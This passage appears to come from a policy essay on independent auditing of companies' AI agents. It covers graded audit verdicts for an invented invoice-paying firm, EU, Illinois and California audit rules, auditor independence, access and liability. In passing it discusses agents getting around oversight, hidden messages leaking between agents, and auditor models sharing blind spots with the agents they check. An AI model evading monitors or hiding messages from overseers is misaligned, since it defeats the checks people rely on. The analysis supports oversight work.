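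Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. An auditor can check a narrower claim, that every such email sent in March with an attachment has a prior approval on the authorisation server naming the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the logs of the agent, the server and the mail gateway match. For another, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the server has no approval. This one email is enough to contradict the claim, provided the server's log is complete. A third email cannot be judged because a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour.

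One exception contradicts a claim about every email, but to support it the auditor needs evidence that the records cover all of them and that each one complied. A sample can't provide that, so a claim that rests on one has to be about a rate. For the invoice company, the findings for one month might look like this, with invented results:

| Claim | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one in 500 of the payments that every agent approved were faulty | Supported, with 95% confidence | Reviewers found no faults in 3,000 random payments and caught half of the planted ones |
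| A checker opened the delivery record before accepting each invoice | Contradicted | The delivery system's complete log shows no such access for 14 accepted invoices |
| Nobody controlled both the requester and the approver of a payment | Undecidable | The bank lists 60 payments for which no record names either |
| Fewer than 2% of private markers leaked from processing agents to checkers | Supported, with 95% confidence | None of 300 markers turned up, in a search that finds 60% of hidden messages |
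| The agents don't favour any supplier or manager | Not examined | Nobody traced who owns the suppliers |

Zhao's method does not cover the auditor's independence, so the opinion should put the three grades above such a table. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that the report should explain what the auditor excluded and why, give the auditor's reasoning and any reservations, and recommend remedies. The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections should go on record. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it.

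The opinion also needs an end date or a list of changes that would end it. At the invoice company, those changes could be a new model version, new instructions for the checkers, or a new way to make payments. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes downgrading a certificate automatically when something important changes, but acknowledges that there is no agreement yet on which changes are important.

The lead auditor should sign by name and take responsibility for the whole audit, including work by subcontractors. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites research finding that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing. A signature also makes it riskier for a respected auditor to put its name on somebody else's work.

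### What it should withhold

An opinion shouldn't claim anything that the records can't show. In Zhao's example, the server's log can prove that someone approved an email from a certain account, but not what that person understood or intended, or who is legally responsible. An auditor can't settle the claim "Our agent is safe" because it specifies no policy, period or records.

The public version should also leave out suppliers' bank details and anything that would help someone cheat on the next audit, such as the wording of the planted invoices and the places where the auditor searched for markers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the full report to the board and the relevant executives, and giving the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. At the invoice company, I would keep the details of future tests from any executive who can instruct the agents, including the finance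 director.

Confidentiality does not justify hiding an unfavourable verdict, a low grade, an exclusion or a refusal of access. If the auditor has to redact a finding, the summary should still show which claim it concerned, so that readers don't mistake the gap for a clean result.

The signatory should withhold the whole opinion if nobody can explain the 60 payments that have no records and those payments are large enough to matter. In that case, the four other verdicts don't justify a favourable conclusion about the company's agents. Accountants call withholding an opinion in this way a disclaimer of opinion, and the signatory should publish the disclaimer with the reason for it.

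## Meeting legal duties and appointing outside auditors

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in the European Union, Illinois or California would force the invoice company to hire such a signatory. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but only of the largest AI developers. California will regulate AI auditors without making anyone hire one. The EU will require an outside assessment for a few kinds of AI system, but not for those that pay suppliers' invoices.

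| Rule | Who has to comply | Start | Independent auditor? | Different models? | Tamper-evident records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Developers and users of high-risk AI | December 2027 or August 2028 | No audit required | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 43 | Developers of high-risk AI | Same dates | For some systems | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The largest AI developers | January 2028 | Yes | No | No |
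| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state recognition | Criteria due by January 2028 | Yes | Not explicitly | No |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | January 2029 | Yes | Not in the official digest | Not in the official digest |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Published in 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | 2023 | Yes | No | No |

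An auditor could probably satisfy any of these rules while using the same model as the agents and relying on logs that an administrator can edit.

### Rules for companies that use agents

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Council of the European Union (2026) says the duties were delayed because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

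A company that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer". Article 26 of the amended AI Act, shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a deployer to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and inform the authorities and the developer or distributor.

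Article 14 requires developers to build systems that people can "effectively" oversee. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they must stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. The Act sets no minimum for how many problems overseers must catch. An auditor could argue that reviewers who reject only 14% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, aren't overseeing the system effectively. The company could reply that its reviewers were trained and able to stop the system.

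Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Two competent people have to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, and a second model's approval wouldn't count as one of the two. The law allows exceptions to this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Developers and deployers have to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. If a company considers six months suitable, an auditor who comes every December could find that it has deleted all logs from before June. By contrast, developers have to keep their technical documentation for ten years. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evidence, so a company could comply by storing its logs in an ordinary database.

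Under Article 25, a deployer can also take on a developer's duties by giving a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose. Suppose the invoice company tells one of its agents to rank job applicants as well. If the agent's system wasn't high-risk before, the company now has to write the technical documentation and complete the assessment itself. The original developer has to help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. An auditor should therefore compare every agent's actual work with the Act's list, because a manager can quickly change an agent's job and may not realise that this also changes its legal status.

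Since 2023, New York City law has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated tools they use for employment decisions. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the law's definition of an independent auditor covers only who controls the auditor, not which models or records the auditor uses.

### Rules for companies that develop AI

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, its developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, as Ghanem and Al-Bander describe it, the developer either does the assessment itself or uses a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Among the listed uses, the approval categories for notified bodies currently cover only biometrics, according to the Council of the European Union. The developer of an agent that ranks job applicants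 will therefore assess its own product.

When a notified body takes part, Article 31 requires it to be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It also can't do consultancy that might conflict with its judgement. But it may use a system it has assessed if its own operations need it, and the article doesn't require its tools to run on a different model from the system it is assessing.

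Ghanem and Al-Bander give the notified-body route a 3, their top grade for control of the auditor. I think that is generous, because the developer normally chooses the notified body and pays its fee. By their own definitions, the route is closer to a 2, although a public authority supervises the auditor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires independent audits for developers of the most capable models. California's and New York's laws on such models have no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

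The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's main safety section. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. The 2028 audits could therefore cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July. But because the developer writes the framework, an auditor might find that it complied fully with weak rules. The Act also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so agents that quietly lose a customer $5 million fall outside the definition.

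The audit report must describe any material departures from the Act, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the audit method, list the people who worked on the audit, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The Act doesn't say that auditors must name the AI models they use, though they could do so when explaining their method. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so these officials may not see everything the auditor wrote.

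The Act also protects whistleblowers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers must give employees an anonymous way to report concerns and give monthly updates to those who use it. Such reports would be valuable to an auditor who can read only what the company provides.

### California's market for auditors

California's governor signed two laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems. The law covers companies that develop or use AI, but it states that none has to hire one of these organisations. Companies can already pay for independent testing, as CIO Dive notes, so the main change is that customers will be able to see which auditors the state has examined.

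A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses a normal market fee, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency also has to consider whether the organisation has any "operational or management dependence" on that company. Someone could argue that an auditor whose tools run on a developer's model depends on that developer operationally. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring auditors and agents to use different models. But that argument wouldn't help the invoice company's customers, because the assessed party is the invoice company, and an auditor using the same outside model as the agents doesn't depend on the invoice company.

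The other law, AB 1405, regulates auditors directly. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer or conduct an audit covered by the law after 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

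An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The digest of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company after the audit has a reason to be lenient, so the invoice company should put the 12-month ban into its own contract.

### Standards, guidance and promises

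ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that it covers the certifier's impartiality but not its models or the integrity of the records. A certificate also concerns how a company manages its AI, so it is not evidence that any particular agent did a task correctly, such as paying the right supplier.

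In September 2026 the British government published a toolkit for managing the risks of AI in the public sector. Teams use it to assess themselves and can lower a risk's score by applying safeguards, such as testing by people independent of the project. The toolkit doesn't specify how independent they must be. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a team could lower its score even if the testers use the same model family as the system and an operator can rewrite the logs. Teams may also have a model estimate how likely a risk is, and a model related to the system could underestimate the risks that the system misses. The toolkit came with a plan to make outside AI assurance more professional and a review that described agent security as under-studied.

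Singapore's framework for agentic AI is also guidance, so an auditor should check any company's statement that it follows the framework. The same applies to the White House accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies that provides for an outside auditor. A customer would need to know who appoints that auditor and whether the auditor can publish findings the company dislikes.

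Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An evaluator who works there every day can see much more than an auditor who visits once a year, but may come to share the staff's assumptions. The company can also withdraw a voluntary invitation. Rotating the evaluators and letting them publish without permission would reduce both problems. METR's review of Anthropic on 5 November, after these pledges, estimated the speed of development but did not assess whether the company's controls met a standard.

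### When auditors use AI themselves

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, examined how the country's six largest audit firms use automated tools. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, it found that none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality, and five had no indicators for measuring it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has stressed that people still need to supervise the output of generative AI.

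The FRC found that the firms had no systematic way of knowing whether the tools made their audits worse. The firms were checking financial accounts, which they have done for a century, so it would be optimistic to assume that a firm new to auditing agents has better measurements.

The invoice company should ask every firm bidding for the audit which models its tools use, how many planted faults they caught, and how often they raised false alarms. It can then give each firm the same 100 real errors made by the company's processing agents and count how many the firm's system accepts. A firm that refuses to name its models could still be good at finding fraud, but its customers would have no reason to believe that its models differ from the ones the agents use.

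### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These conditions rule out the crudest forms of influence, but the law sets no minimum term for the auditor and no conditions for replacing it. A developer that dislikes this year's report can hire a different auditor next year, which gives the current one an incentive to write a favorable report.

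It is also unclear whether an auditor may sell the developer other services. Illinois bans a "financial interest in the other party", and a court might or might not count a large consulting contract as one. Arthur Andersen, for example, owned no part of Enron but earned more from it for other work than for the audit. The EU's rule for notified bodies is clearer because it mentions consultancy.

The invoice company can set stricter terms in its contract:

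| Decision | Terms that invite pressure | Better terms |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The finance director picks one | Board members who don't manage the company pick one |
| Setting the fee | The company pays after accepting the report | The fee is fixed in advance and due even if the auditor withholds an opinion |
| Dismissing the auditor | Management can end the contract at any time | Only the board can end it early, and both sides publish their reasons |
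| Selling other services | The auditor also sells the company AI agents | The auditor sells it nothing else |

Under these terms, the company would still pay its own auditor. To change that, a bank, an insurer or a group of large customers would have to appoint and pay the auditor, and the company would have to grant the auditor access by contract. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate audit, since it pays for undetected faults. The insurer might recover the cost through a higher premium, but the auditor would no longer risk losing its client by upsetting the company's managers.

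### What access the auditor needs

Illinois gives the auditor access to everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. These restrictions can be sensible, because an auditor's laptop containing the developer's security plans would be an attractive target. But they could also force the auditor to analyse the records on the developer's computers, perhaps with the developer's own model. An auditor facing these restrictions should insist on bringing its own machine and model. The developer can keep the machine on site and wipe it after the audit.

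At the invoice company, the auditor would need at least the following:

| Access | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Read-only accounts on the login, payment and delivery systems | To list the agents and compare their reports with what other systems recorded |
| Every version of the agents' instructions and permissions | To find out who could control a payment's requester and approver |
| Statements straight from the bank | To find payments missing from the company's log |
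| Permission to plant faulty invoices and markers | To measure what the checkers and searches miss |
| Private interviews with reviewers and administrators | To hear about pressure that no log would show |
| Version records from the model's developer | To confirm which model ran |

The company can't grant the last item on its own. For high-risk systems, the EU Act will require a written agreement in which the model's supplier promises the system's developer the information and technical access needed to comply. The invoice company's system isn't high-risk, so the company has to negotiate such a clause itself, preferably before signing a contract for 600 agents.

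### Who is liable when an AI employee causes harm

An AI employee can't be sued and owns nothing, so a victim has to claim from a person or a company, usually the company that uses the agent. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after a chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but few are likely to let a company avoid responsibility by calling its software an employee.

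If the invoice company's agents send $50,000 to a forger's account, the company normally still owes the real supplier that amount. It can try to recover its loss from the forger, the bank or the model's developer, but its contract with the developer may limit the developer's liability to a small amount. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software that comes on the market after 9 December 2026, but it provides for compensation to individuals for harms such as injuries and damaged private property, not to companies for lost payments.

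Employees can share the responsibility. If an administrator removed the $10,000 approval limit without permission, the company could discipline that person and perhaps claim damages. This is one reason the inventory should name whoever deployed each agent and everyone who can instruct it. Without those names, a court may know that the company is liable but not whether a dishonest director, a careless administrator or a software fault caused the loss.

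The auditor may also be liable if it signed an opinion without doing the work. Countries differ on whether customers who relied on the opinion can claim, or only the company that hired the auditor. Notified bodies in the EU have to carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the risk. Under GovBuddy's text of SB 813, an audit that followed a recognised standard will be relevant but not conclusive evidence in a California lawsuit over harm from AI. If the invoice company used a clean audit to show that it took care, the supplier could use the report's exclusions to show where the company didn't.

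Only the Illinois attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations of the state's law. The Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private lawsuits under them, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains, but someone harmed by a model may still be able to sue for negligence.

### Whether audits should be compulsory

The politicians behind the new laws defend them mainly as a way to prevent harm. Senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, wants safeguards in place before a catastrophe, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, adds that states must act because the federal government is unable or unwilling to.

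I think a stronger argument for requiring audits is that a company that expects a bad result can skip a voluntary one, so the audits that customers see will come mostly from companies that expected to pass. Many of the people whom a failure would hurt aren't customers, so they can't demand an audit in a contract. Britain tried voluntary company audits before making them compulsory again in 1900. A requirement also gives auditors steadier work, which may encourage them to train specialists.

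Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest developers, since a $1 million audit would be at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the Illinois law covers. It is a serious objection for smaller companies, and regulation can raise the price. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an early version of the auditor register. If fees covered the full amount and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which could drive out small audit firms.

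Developers also have real secrets, and an auditor who learns how to get around a company's controls could sell or lose that knowledge. Redaction and on-site work can reduce this danger, but the people who rely on the audit must then accept conclusions they can't examine, so secrecy makes the auditor's independence more important. Illinois could have let the attorney general routinely read the full report. That would have exposed the secrets to a few officials, but it would also have let someone outside the company question the redactions.

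The shortage of expertise is harder to solve quickly. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, and many of those experts work for the developers that need auditing. A new firm might have only five clients of similar size, so it would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Strict rules about past employment would make auditors more independent but leave fewer people able to find subtle faults. Starting with the largest developers, as Illinois does, limits the number of audits while the profession grows.

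I worry most about false assurance. A company that has to buy an audit but doesn't want one will look for the cheapest firm that meets the legal definition. Under all the rules above, that firm could use the same model that powers the agents to review logs the company can edit, find no problems, and sign off. Customers might then trust the company more than if it had never been audited. Lawmakers could reduce this danger without setting any technical standard by requiring auditors to state in every report which models they used and who could have changed the records.
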